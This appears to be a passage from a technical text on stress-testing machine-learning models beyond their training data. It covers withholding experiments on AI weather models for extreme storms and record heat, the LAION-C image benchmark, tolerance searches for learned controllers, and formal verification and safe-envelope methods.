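The search started from the weather of 22 September 2022, when Hurricane Fiona was over the Atlantic. Its goal was to find small changes to that starting state that would bring a storm to the American East Coast two days later, as Hurricane Sandy came in 2012. NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with learned corrections, ran the forecast. The search then traced the remaining gap between the forecast and the target back to the starting state, adjusted that state and repeated the process 1,000 times. One penalty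 kept the changes small, and another suppressed noise that would die away almost at once. Lower central pressure means a stronger storm, and the resulting storm reached 919 hectopascals (hPa), compared with 940 for Sandy and 976 in the unaltered forecast.

Hakim and Agrawal checked whether the storm was plausible. A finer version of the same model produced a slightly weaker storm of 929 hPa from the same starting state. The cold air aloft that strengthened the storm reached −22°C, one or two degrees below the record for that date and hour at two weather-balloon stations. They also made 1,000 random changes of similar size to the starting state, and none produced a storm remotely like it.

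So the storm looks possible but very unlikely, and the method gives no probability for it. The model is also too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. Any search of this kind also risks exploiting the model's mistakes, because it uses whatever the model responds to. Running the altered start in an unrelated weather model would be a stronger check than running it in a finer version of the same one.

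### Distortions that the model already knows

ImageNet-C, published in 2019, became the standard test of image classifiers on unfamiliar inputs. It adds noise, blur, weather effects or digital faults such as compression to ImageNet's validation pictures. These changes were new to a model trained only on clean ImageNet pictures, but many newer models train on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, where blurred and heavily compressed photographs are common.

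Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a public web-scale dataset, for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions and related ideas, and easily found similar pictures. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean only that the model has seen such pictures before. They designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web:

| Distortion | What happens to the picture |
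|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small pictures of similar colour replace its tiles |
| Glitched | Segments and colour channels shift, with horizontal lines on top |
| Vertical Lines | Bent vertical line segments replace the image but keep its colours |
| Geometric Shapes | Overlapping squares, circles and stars cover it |
| Stickers | Patches from other images hide parts of the object |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Neighbouring squares of a grid become brighter and darker |

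Each distortion has five levels of intensity. The task is to sort pictures into 16 classes, such as dog, boat or chair. With 273 pictures per class, six distortions and five levels, the test has 131,040 images. Li and colleagues ran it on 58 vision models, and tried GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset. They also tested 19 people in a dark room, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class.

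Average accuracy was much lower on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, where it stayed near or above 60%. The models also differed more on LAION-C. For nine models trained on web data, the standard deviation of their scores was about 27 percentage points, compared with about 10 on other tests of this kind. The best models matched or beat the best people, whereas people had done better than models in earlier comparisons on unfamiliar pictures.

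Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C lies further outside the training data than ImageNet-C. The first is the search, which shows that ImageNet-C's distortions appear in the training data but can't show that LAION-C's are absent from it.

The second is difficulty, which is weak evidence because a picture can be hard without being unfamiliar. A nearly black photograph is hard for any model, even one trained on many dark photographs. Li and colleagues also set the highest intensity so that either people or one model did no better than guessing. Where people can only guess, the picture is invalid by Riccio and Tonella's definition, even though the original label is known. A tester using LAION-C should therefore report each intensity level separately and treat a failure as clear evidence only where people succeed.

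The third is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a network extracts from two sets of pictures. If the features have means μ<sub>1</sub> and μ<sub>2</sub> and covariances Σ<sub>1</sub> and Σ<sub>2</sub>, the distance is

‖μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>2</sub>‖² + tr(Σ<sub>1</sub> + Σ<sub>2</sub> − 2(Σ<sub>1</sub>Σ<sub>2</sub>)<sup>1/2</sup>).

The FID from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This supports the claim for the dataset as a whole, but some individual pictures may still be familiar, since FID compares whole sets. The distance may also shrink for later models, because anyone can now add LAION-C's distortions to their training data.

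### Withholding strong storms from a weather model

The surest way to know that a model has never seen something is to remove it from the training data and retrain the model. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) does this with FourCastNet, a learned model that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps. FourCastNet is trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

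The team made five versions of the training data from the years 1979 to 2015. They measured a storm's strength by its lowest air pressure at sea level. In ERA5, a tropical pressure below 988 hPa corresponds roughly to a cyclone of Category 3 to 5, and one below 970 hPa to Category 5, the strongest. They trained five models on each version, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

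| Training data | What the team removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | A random quarter of the data, but no strong tropical storms | About as good as with the full data |
| No strong storms | Every sample with a tropical pressure below 988 hPa, also a quarter of the data | Far too weak |
| No strong storms in the Western Pacific | Such samples from that basin only | Storms there intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |
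| No strong storms in the North Atlantic | Such samples from that basin only | Storms there intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |

The random removal controls for the smaller training set. Models trained without a random quarter of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it, so the missing storms must have caused the failure.

The models trained without strong storms forecast that a growing storm would strengthen for about a day, until its pressure approached 988 hPa, and then almost stop strengthening. When the storm was already below that pressure at the start, they forecast that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all their forecasts stayed above 980 hPa for five days, whereas nearly all of the 255 forecasts from the models trained on the full data went below 970 hPa. The test storms required the models to extrapolate far beyond their training data. If ordinary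 tropical pressure is about 1,010 hPa, the deepest storms left in training were 22 hPa below it, and the test storms were at least 40 hPa below it.

A standard evaluation would have missed all this. The models trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones, and nothing in their forecasts indicated that the intensity was wrong.

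Removing strong storms from only one basin had a much smaller effect. Overall, the models trained without strong Western Pacific storms did worse there than the full-data models, but they did about as well on 3 of the 13 test storms. They had evidently learned from strong storms in other oceans, even though the inputs implicitly reveal the location. The Western Pacific is a harder test than the North Atlantic because it accounts for about 51% of the samples removed in the global version, compared with only about 9% for the North Atlantic.

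Pressure alone didn't determine whether a storm was unfamiliar to the model. The training data without strong tropical storms still contained many winter storms at higher latitudes with pressures below 988 hPa. These didn't help the model with strong tropical storms, probably because temperature contrasts drive winter storms, while heat from condensing water drives tropical ones. A tester who checked only the global range of pressures would therefore have wrongly concluded that a Category 5 storm was inside the training data.

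### Borrowing from other places

The Dubai flood of April 2024 is a real example of the same distinction. ERA5 shows about 60 mm of rain around the city in 12 hours, while the highest value there in the training data was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that the learned model GraphCast forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead.

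They distinguish two explanations for this success. In *extrapolation*, the model predicts the heavy rain by generalizing from weaker storms in the same place. In *translocation*, it generalizes from equally strong or stronger storms of the same kind elsewhere. Dubai's storm was a regional gray swan, unprecedented there but not globally. A global gray swan is stronger than any similar event anywhere in the training data.

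Because training GraphCast again from scratch would have cost too much, the team continued training the finished model on altered data, in which no similar storm outside Dubai produced more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours. The model's forecast for Dubai then fell to slightly above 30 mm. It still forecast the winds and pressure patterns correctly, and its average accuracy over 72 other forecasts barely changed.

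The result with capped rain shows that GraphCast's forecast for Dubai depends on what it learned from rain elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the model can't extrapolate, because capping keeps the strong storms in the training data but teaches the model that they bring no more than 30 mm. Even a model that could have extrapolated from weaker storms might learn this false limit.

An input inside the training range can also be too hard for the model. GraphCast had trained on a similar storm with 126 mm in 12 hours, yet it forecast only 30 to 60 mm for five later storms that brought 90 mm or more, partly because these models smooth out small features, especially at long lead times. Another model, FuXi, forecast about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead and 44 mm one day ahead. The event was equally unfamiliar in both forecasts, so its rarity can't explain why the earlier one was lower.

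StormGen, a different kind of model, passed a withholding test. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, built it to generate possible continuations of a storm over southeast Texas from the storm's first hours. They withheld the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, and trained it on the rest. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of the generated versions, about 11 out of 32, came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and peak intensity. This share didn't fall steadily as storms became more severe.

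This is consistent with the FourCastNet result, because StormGen had an easier task. The team told StormGen to produce an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict whether a storm would become extreme. The team also withheld combinations of length and intensity, so StormGen may have seen equally long storms and equally intense ones separately. Because every test storm was extreme, the test couldn't penalise a generator for making extreme storms too often.

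### Record heat and the choice of score

An easier alternative to withholding training data is to wait for events that exceed everything in it. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) collected all cases in 2018 and 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 record for their location and calendar month. In 2020, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid cell and time separately.

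A study published in April 2026 compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the high-resolution forecast that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) computes from physical equations. The learned models were mostly better over all weather, but HRES was better for record-breaking events at almost every forecast range. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as if something capped their forecasts near the old record. The study concluded that the models had a structural problem with extrapolation, and that newer models that forecast probabilities would likely share it.

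Two studies in October 2026 challenged that conclusion. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) points out that HRES and the learned models were forecasting different things. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast the average of all possible outcomes, whereas HRES computes one possible outcome, which can be as extreme as the real one.

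A forecast of the average looks bad if the tester selects only the days when a record fell. Suppose the record is 40°C and a perfect forecaster knows that tomorrow's temperature is normally distributed with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. The best single forecast is 38°C. A record falls on 16% of such days, and the average temperature on those days is 41.1°C, so the forecast is about 3°C too low. On days that beat the record by at least 2°C, it is nearly 5°C too low. The error grows with the margin even though the forecaster has made no mistake. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) make the same point about the growing errors in the April study in *Beyond the record*.

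Zhang and colleagues knew of the selection problem and repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast, rather than the outcome, exceeded the record. HRES still performed better, but this comparison was also between an average and a single outcome. When Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined forecasts for 2020, they found that changing only the reference dataset, which served as the truth, could reverse the ranking of models.

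A fairer test uses models that forecast a range of outcomes and scores them on all days, so that both missed records and false alarms count. Wessel and colleagues did this for heat in 2022, comparing two learned models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different states. They used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower scores are better.

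| Forecast of record heat | Improvement in Brier score over the physics-based ensemble, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | – | 39–45% |
| The same ensemble with a statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (GenCast) | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (FGN) | 24% | 9–17% |

The last column alone would be misleading. The simple correction does as well there as the learned models, partly because it forecasts records too often, which the Brier score penalises.

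Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four learned models with the same physics-based ensemble, including on events far beyond the old records. The learned models were better for heat and cold at almost every forecast range and margin beyond the record. Their advantage for heat grew with the margin, partly because the physics-based ensemble forecast extreme records too often. For wind, their advantage shrank at larger margins and longer forecast ranges.

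These results overturn the general claim that learned weather models fail beyond historical records, but not the withholding experiment, because the records broken were local. Britain's heat in July 2022 was unprecedented there, but the training data held many hotter days in Spain, so a model could succeed by translocation. Some of the events may not have been new even locally, because Wessel and colleagues took their records from 1979 to 2017, whereas the version of WeatherNext 2 behind the public forecasts for 2022 had trained on data up to 2021. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by using records up to 2021.

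### Newer models on 178 cyclones

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, three models that forecast a range of outcomes, on 125 tropical cyclones from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. They scored each model by the probability it gave to the places where each storm went.

Among the earlier storms that could be scored, GenCast beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 68%, and FourCastNet 3 beat it on 58%. Among the 2025 storms, FGN beat the ensemble on about 90%, and a newer version of GenCast beat it on 78%. But both 2025 models still tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average.

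The storms kept a realistic structure despite the weak winds. Stronger winds should go with lower pressure, and the rank correlation between the two was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the reference data. This is better than in the 2025 experiment, where the winds near the centre of FourCastNet's storms didn't fit the pressure field, even with the full training data.

Chalumeau and colleagues withheld no storms from the models' training data, which covered decades that included Category 5 cyclones. The results therefore show how well the models forecast rare events, but not whether they can forecast storms stronger than any in their training data. ERA5, on which all three models trained, underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, so the weak winds are not a sign of failed extrapolation. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* supports this explanation.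 Its model, WeatherNext Cyclones, also trained on a database of historical cyclones. On storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, intensity and size were as accurate as those that leading operational models made at least a day later.

### When the training data are secret or too large to search

A tester can show that an input lies outside the declared domain without seeing any training data, because the declaration sets the boundary. Knowing that the landing-pad detector finds people in fog is useful to the operator whether or not fog appeared in training. The training data matter when the tester wants to make a broader claim, such as that the detector would also cope with smoke or blowing sand because it copes with unfamiliar weather.

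Searching a similar public dataset can cast doubt on a claim that a kind of input is missing from a model's secret training data, but can't prove it. If LAION contains many foggy pictures, a secret collection from the web probably does too. But finding no fog in 3,000 random pictures from LAION shows only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.1% of its pictures are foggy. At that rate, a collection of 400 million could still contain nearly 400,000 foggy pictures. Searching captions covers more pictures but misses fog the captions don't mention. The developer can do better by searching the secret data for the nearest matches to each test input and reporting how close they are, without releasing the data.

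Events after the training cutoff can't be in the training data, provided the developer states the cutoff precisely. But a new event may closely resemble older ones from somewhere else, as Dubai's flood did.

Testers can also run a withholding experiment on a smaller model of the same type. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet partly because it takes little computing power to train. Each model took about a week on four graphics processors, so all 25 needed about 700 processor-days. They expect their finding to hold for other weather models that learn in the same way, but they call this speculation. A tester who has the large model's weights can test it directly by training it further on altered data, as in the Dubai study.

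A simulated world lets the tester control both the training data and the truth. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained a learned model on 100 years from a simple climate simulator. They compared the model's heat waves with those in 50,000 simulated summers, which contained events far rarer than any it was likely to have seen in training. The model misestimated how often heat waves occur, even for events expected every few decades. For France, its estimates happened to be right at a return period of about 2,000 years, where the estimated curve crossed the true one, so a test at that point alone would have missed the errors.

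## Loosening assumptions to find where the model fails

Once a tester can make meaningful inputs outside the declared domain, the next step is to find how far outside it the model keeps working. The tester ranks the assumptions by importance, loosens the top one in steps while keeping everything else nominal, and plots performance against the size of the deviation. The tester then loosens several assumptions together.

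### Choosing which assumption to loosen first

Assumptions deserve attention in proportion to how often they are violated and how serious the consequences could be. One example is a driverless shuttle that travels at 10 metres per second. The figures below are illustrative and rate severity from 1 to 100.

| Assumption | Trips that violate it | Worst plausible cost | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road dry enough to brake at 5 m/s² | 10% | 100 (hits a pedestrian) | 10 |
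| Speed at most 10 m/s | 2% | 100 (hits a pedestrian) | 2 |
| Camera lens clean | 0.5% | 100 (hits a pedestrian) | 0.5 |
| Position error below 1 m | 20% | 1 (stops beside the wrong door) | 0.2 |

Ranking by frequency alone would put the position error first. The predicted consequences are only guesses, and the tests show whether they occur. If nobody knows how often an assumption fails, the tester should enter the highest plausible frequency instead of zero.

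### Loosening one assumption in steps

Suppose the shuttle notices a pedestrian 20.5 metres ahead and takes half a second to react. At speed *v* and deceleration *a*, it travels 0.5*v* + *v*²/(2*a*) metres before it stops. In nominal conditions that is 15 metres, which leaves 5.5 to spare. Here is the effect of weakening the brakes in steps:

| Loss of braking | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
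| Deceleration (m/s²) | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Distance to spare (m) | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.2 | −1.2 |

The shuttle tolerates a 30% loss but not a 40% loss. A pass/fail record would show only four passes followed by a failure. The distances also show the failure approaching, because the margin shrinks by more at each step. One more run, at a 35% loss, leaves 0.1 metres and locates the limit closely enough for most purposes.

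A real performance curve comes from test runs, so chance affects it. Using the same routes, pedestrians and starting positions at every step reduces this effect, because changes in the result then come mostly from the brakes.

*Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) compared learned controllers with conventional ones on simulated machines, plotting each controller's safety margin over a 20 × 20 grid of deviations. The learned controllers' margins changed more abruptly than those of the conventional controllers, which often declined smoothly. For example, the margin of a learned cruise control dropped suddenly when the maximum acceleration of the car in front reached about 0.17. The margin of a learned water-tank controller went from positive to negative near an inflow rate of 0.1.

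They offer this as an observation that needs more study, and learned controllers don't always tolerate less deviation than conventional ones. On the water tank, the nearest failure they found was at a distance of 0.30 from nominal conditions for the learned controller and only 0.06 for the conventional one.

The choice of steps matters when results change abruptly. If the shuttle's controller failed only at decelerations between 4.2 and 4.3, steps of 0.5 would miss the failure. Repeatedly halving the interval between a pass and a failure would also miss it, because that method finds one crossing and assumes there are no others. A tester can start with even steps, add finer ones wherever the margin changes quickly, and try a few random values in between.

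### When two harmless deviations fail together

Loosening assumptions one at a time can give a false sense of safety, because deviations that are harmless alone may cause a failure together. With brakes 20% weaker, the shuttle stops with 3.0 metres to spare. With normal brakes and a speed 10% too high, it stops with 2.9 metres to spare.

The two deviations use up 2.5 and 2.6 metres of the original 5.5, so adding them predicts that 0.4 metres will remain when both occur. The shuttle actually needs 0.5 × 11 + 11²/(2 × 4) = 20.6 metres to stop, and it hits the pedestrian at about 1 metre per second. The prediction fails because the formula divides the square of the speed by the deceleration, so extra speed adds more stopping distance when the brakes are weak, an effect statisticians call an interaction.

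Even without an interaction, losses can add up to more than the margin. If the shuttle took 0.9 seconds to react instead of 0.5, it would lose 4 metres and still stop in time. With the weaker brakes as well, it would lose 6.5 metres, which is more than the margin.

The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of assumptions. If each of six assumptions has five levels, one of them nominal, there are 24 single deviations and 240 pairs. Including the nominal case, that makes 265 of the 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625 possible combinations. Testing only these 265 would miss a failure that needs three deviations at once. Each combination may also need many runs, so testers often replace the grid with a search that moves towards combinations where the margin is small.

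### Tolerance, defined exactly

Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) defined this kind of search precisely in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*. They studied controllers trained in a simulator by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. A simulator never matches the real machine exactly. Friction, mass or motor response may differ, so a controller that is safe in simulation may be unsafe on the real machine.

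They describe such differences by a list of parameters, δ, with nominal values δ<sub>0</sub>. Let *M*<sup>δ</sup> be the system with those parameter values, π the controller and φ the requirement. A trajectory σ is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and ρ(φ, σ) is the margin by which that run meets the requirement, with a negative number for a violation. The *tolerance* of π is the largest set Δ such that

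ρ(φ, σ) ≥ 0 for every δ in Δ and every trajectory σ of *M*<sup>δ</sup> under π.

The definition is strict because it covers every trajectory. If wind or sensor noise can produce a violation in one run out of a million, the deviation lies outside the tolerance. After finding a violation, a tester should therefore repeat ordinary runs at that deviation to estimate how often violations occur. Zhang and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of the definition to future work.

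The margin comes from *signal temporal logic*, a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. For a condition that must always hold, the margin is the smallest one over the whole run. For a condition that must hold at some point in a period, such as "come to a stop within 3 seconds", it is the largest one in that period. If two conditions must both hold, the smaller of their margins counts.

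Suppose a car must stay within 1 metre of the centre line and below 2 metres per second. At three moments it is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 metres from the line, and its speeds are 1.5, 1.7 and 1.6 metres per second. The margins are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 for position and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 for speed, so the run's score, which is its smallest margin, is 0.1. If the tester measured position in centimetres instead, the smallest position margin would be 10, and the score would be 0.3, the smallest speed margin. The conditions therefore need scaling so that equal margins are about equally serious.

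### Why the search is for the smallest violating deviation

Computing the whole tolerance is generally out of reach. The set can have any shape, even several separate pieces, and each point in it requires a claim about every possible run. Zhang and colleagues look instead for a deviation that breaks the requirement, and want the one closest to nominal:

minimise ‖δ − δ<sub>0</sub>‖ subject to min<sub>σ</sub> ρ(φ, σ) < 0.

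Large deviations that make the model fail are easy to find but uninformative. For example, any shuttle fails without brakes, and its controller was never designed for that case. Engineers want to deal with smaller deviations first because these are usually more likely in practice and retraining a controller takes a lot of resources.

The search for a violating run at fixed parameters was already called *falsification*. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) illustrates it with a car's automatic transmission. The car starts at rest, and the search chooses how the throttle and brake change over time to make it violate a requirement. To keep the problem finite, the search can choose values at evenly spaced times and join them with straight lines. A 30-second run with a value every 5 seconds then has seven throttle and seven brake settings, or 14 numbers to search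 over.

### The two-layer algorithm

Zhang and colleagues use a two-layer search. The upper layer searches for deviations, and the lower layer searches for the worst run at each one.

1. The tester chooses a range for each parameter and a limit on the number of simulations.
2. The upper layer proposes several deviations within those ranges.
3. For each deviation, the program sets the simulator's parameters to match.
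4. The lower layer runs the controller many times from different starting conditions and looks for the smallest margin.
5. The upper layer scores each deviation by that margin and by its distance from nominal, and records the best violation so far.
6. It uses the scores to propose new deviations, and the process repeats from step 3 until the simulations run out.

Both layers use CMA-ES, a search method that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards those that score best. It uses only the scores, so the tester doesn't need to know how the simulator and controller work internally. With 100 deviations and 100 runs for each, one search takes 10,000 simulations.

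A simpler, one-layer search varies deviations and runs together and minimises the sum of margin and distance. Suppose deviation A is at distance 0.15 and just breaks the requirement, with a margin of −0.01, while deviation B is at distance 0.40 with a margin of −0.50. The sums are 0.14 and −0.10, so the search selects B, although the tester wants the smaller deviation, A. Zhang and colleagues saw this in their experiments, where the one-layer search had trouble settling on small deviations that barely broke the requirement.

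### CarRun, worked through

In CarRun, a simulated car has to drive between two boundary lines without crossing them and stay below a speed limit. Two parameters can deviate. The turn multiplier scales the controller's steering commands and is nominally 20.0, and the speed multiplier scales its speed commands and is nominally 0.5. Zhang and colleagues compare two deviations that a search might have to choose between:

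| | Turn multiplier | Speed multiplier | Distance from nominal | Smallest margin | Similarity to the nominal worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation A | 16.566 | 0.409 | 0.190 | 0.130 | 0.900 |
| Deviation B | 15.136 | 0.447 | 0.184 | 0.125 | 0.995 |

Both margins are positive, so neither deviation is a violation. The two deviations also have nearly equal distances and margins, which gives the upper layer almost no guidance on where to look next.

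The last column gives the cosine of the angle between the worst run at each deviation and the worst run under nominal conditions, with each run treated as a long list of numbers. A value of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. The angle is about 6° for B and 26° for A, so the car behaves almost as usual at B and noticeably differently at A.

Zhang and colleagues reason that training fits a controller closely to its training conditions, and that a change in its worst run suggests it is leaving those conditions. Their heuristic therefore steers the search towards A. This is plausible but won't always work, since a car can drive differently and remain safe.

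### Results on six systems

They tested the method on six simulated systems and ran three searches per system with each method. The table gives the distance to the nearest violation and, in brackets, the total number of violations found.

| System | One-layer search | Two-layer search | Two-layer search with the heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced on a cart | 0.300 (90) | 0.285 (69) | 0.256 (79) |
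| Lunar lander | None found | 0.026 (74) | 0.020 (84) |
| Car driving in a circle | 0.143 (11) | 0.102 (22) | 0.068 (57) |
| CarRun | 0.191 (25) | 0.161 (68) | 0.156 (109) |
| Adaptive cruise control | Not possible with the tool | 0.110 (43) | 0.138 (110) |
| Water tank | 0.299 (300) | 0.296 (54) | 0.319 (45) |

The two-layer search found a nearer violation than the one-layer search wherever the two could be compared, though the difference was tiny on the water tank. Adding the heuristic helped the two-layer search find an even nearer violation on four systems, but gave worse results on cruise control and the water tank.

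On cruise control, the heuristic found more than twice as many violations, but its nearest violation was farther away than the other version's. A tester who went by the number of violations would have chosen the wrong method. Each version had only three searches, so some of the smaller differences, such as 0.161 against 0.156 on CarRun, may be luck. If simulations take little enough compute, it makes sense to run both versions and keep the nearest violation from either.

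The CarRun result also shows that tolerance depends on direction. The controller failed at a distance of 0.156, but the search found no failure at A or B, which are farther away. It would therefore be wrong to say that this controller "tolerates deviations up to 0.18", even though it passed two tests at about that distance.

### What a violation and a failed search each establish

If a deviation from the assumptions produces a violation, that deviation lies outside the tolerance. Any claim of a safe region that includes it is false, however many other tests passed. If the failure occurred in a simulator, the tester still has to check that the real machine behaves the same way.

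A larger deviation from nominal conditions can be safe even when a smaller one causes a violation. The shuttle hits the pedestrian when its brakes are 40% weaker, but if it also drives more slowly, at 9 metres per second, it stops safely in 18 metres. The lower speed is a further departure from nominal conditions.

A search that finds no violation doesn't prove that the system is safe. In Zhang and colleagues' 2023 experiments on a cruise control with a conventional controller, two of three random searches of 100 deviations each found no violation. CMA-ES found violations in all three of its searches, so the random searches had missed them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes *SoundnessBench*, a set of test problems that includes violations its designers made hard for standard search methods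 to find.

The 2023 experiments also include a system that controls an engine's air-fuel mixture. Neither method found a violation with either of two controllers. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the system was always safe within the range of sensor errors they tried, but their evidence supports only a weaker claim. By the earlier rule for random tests without a failure, their 300 random deviations per controller give 95% confidence that less than 1% of the range is unsafe, provided the lower layer would have found the bad run at any unsafe deviation. The rule doesn't apply to CMA-ES, because it chooses each set of deviations based on earlier results.

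### How the choice of distance changes the answer

Which change is smallest depends on how the tester measures distance, because parameters with different units have no natural common scale. Zhang and colleagues put A at a distance of 0.190 from nominal and B at 0.184, so B is slightly closer. Dividing each change by a range of about 30 for the turn multiplier and 0.6 for the speed multiplier reproduces their figures to within 0.001. If the tester instead divides each change by the parameter's nominal value, the changes are 17% and 18% for A and 24% and 11% for B. The distances are then 0.250 for A and 0.265 for B, so A is closer.

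A drawback of scaling by the range is that if the tester doubles the range of turn multipliers to search, every change in turning counts half as much, even though the car hasn't changed.

Which deviation counts as smaller also depends on how the parameter changes are combined. Suppose one deviation changes a single parameter by 0.25 and another changes two parameters by 0.20 each. Straight-line distance gives 0.25 for the first and 0.28 for the second, so the first is smaller. Counting only the largest change gives 0.25 and 0.20, so the second is smaller.

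Small deviations were preferred because they are more likely, so the scale should reflect likelihood where data exist. A simple way to do this is to divide each parameter's change by its standard deviation in service. If steering response has a standard deviation of 5% and speed response has one of 20%, A is 3.6 standard deviations from nominal and B is 4.9. If those percentages are swapped, A is at 3.7 and B is at 2.4. If deviations are independent and normally distributed around the nominal values, the nearest violation on this scale also has the highest probability density.

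Without such data, the tester can report the nearest violation under two or three scales, along with the raw parameter values so that others can recompute the distance once measurements are available.

### Bounding the tolerance from inside

*Formal verification* proves that a requirement holds for a whole set of conditions, including values that nobody has run. The shuttle's formula allows such a proof by hand because stopping distance rises with speed and falls with deceleration. At 10.5 metres per second and a deceleration of 4, the shuttle stops in 19.0 metres, so it also stops in time at every lower speed with equal or stronger braking, and that whole region lies inside the tolerance.

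A neural network rarely has such a simple formula, so a verifier calculates bounds instead. Suppose a network copies an input *x* between −1 and 1 to two places and subtracts one copy from the other. The true output is always 0. A verifier that tracks only the range of each copy bounds the output between −2 and 2, so it can't confirm that the output stays between −1 and 1. If the verifier splits the input at 0 and treats the halves separately, it bounds the output between −1 and 1 for each half, and the proof succeeds. Many verifiers bound and split in this way, but with much tighter bounds.

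The example also shows why a failed proof doesn't mean that the system is unsafe. The bounds may just be too loose.

A controller is harder to verify than a single network output because each action changes the next input. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) calculates boxes that contain every state the system could reach at each control step and between steps. If no box up to a given step touches an unsafe state, the controller is certified safe up to that step. If all the boxes at one step also lie within those of the step before, the certificate holds indefinitely. To cover deviations, a tester could let brake strength take any value in a range instead of fixing it in this calculation.

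When certification fails, the method looks for a different action. It may have to go back several steps from the unsafe state, because a car can already be moving too fast to stop in time. The method then changes only the affected parts of the controller, and it has repaired controllers for cruise control, docking and driving. These controllers divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each, which makes them easier to verify than an ordinary network.

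The main limit on this kind of analysis is scale. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) says it is practical only for controllers with up to hundreds of neurons, because the calculated sets become too loose as networks grow. The paper calls direct verification of motion planners with millions of neurons intractable, and instead verifies a small controller that follows the planner's path. Kresse and colleagues point out that for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the system will reach an unsafe state.

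Verifiers can attempt larger networks when they have to check only one output at a time. The 2026 competition includes aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, five inputs and a limit of 116 seconds per property. It also includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, for which some properties cover changes to a single pixel.

One set of problems in the competition directly addresses distribution shift. A generator network produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier has to prove that the classifier labels them all correctly. A proof covers every image the generator can produce within the stated limits, but not real slanted handwriting that the generator can't reproduce.

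Verifiers can also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one.

Testers can use proof and search together. If a verifier certifies the model for every brake loss up to 20% and a search finds a failure at 35%, the smallest brake loss that causes a failure is above 20% and no higher than 35%. More computing time can narrow this range from either end.

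### Safe envelopes when deviations have no size

Some deviations have no numerical size, such as a nurse pressing keys in an unexpected order. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) handles these by listing the states of the machine's surroundings and the actions that lead from one state to another. A deviation is a set of transitions that the original description did not allow. The *safe envelope* consists of the largest such sets under which the machine still meets its requirement.

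One deviation is larger than another only if it contains all the same transitions and more, so comparing them requires no distance measure. The envelope can therefore have several largest sets, none of which contains another. For a finite model, every deviation contained in one of these sets is safe, and every other feasible deviation can lead to a violation.

The main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw caused overdoses, several of them fatal. In the normal workflow, a nurse types "x" for X-rays or "e" for electrons, presses "enter", waits for the message "beam ready" and presses "b" to fire. A part called the flattener must be in place whenever the machine fires X-rays. Both the Therac-25 and its predecessor, the Therac-20, meet this requirement in the normal workflow, so ordinary verification shows no difference between them.

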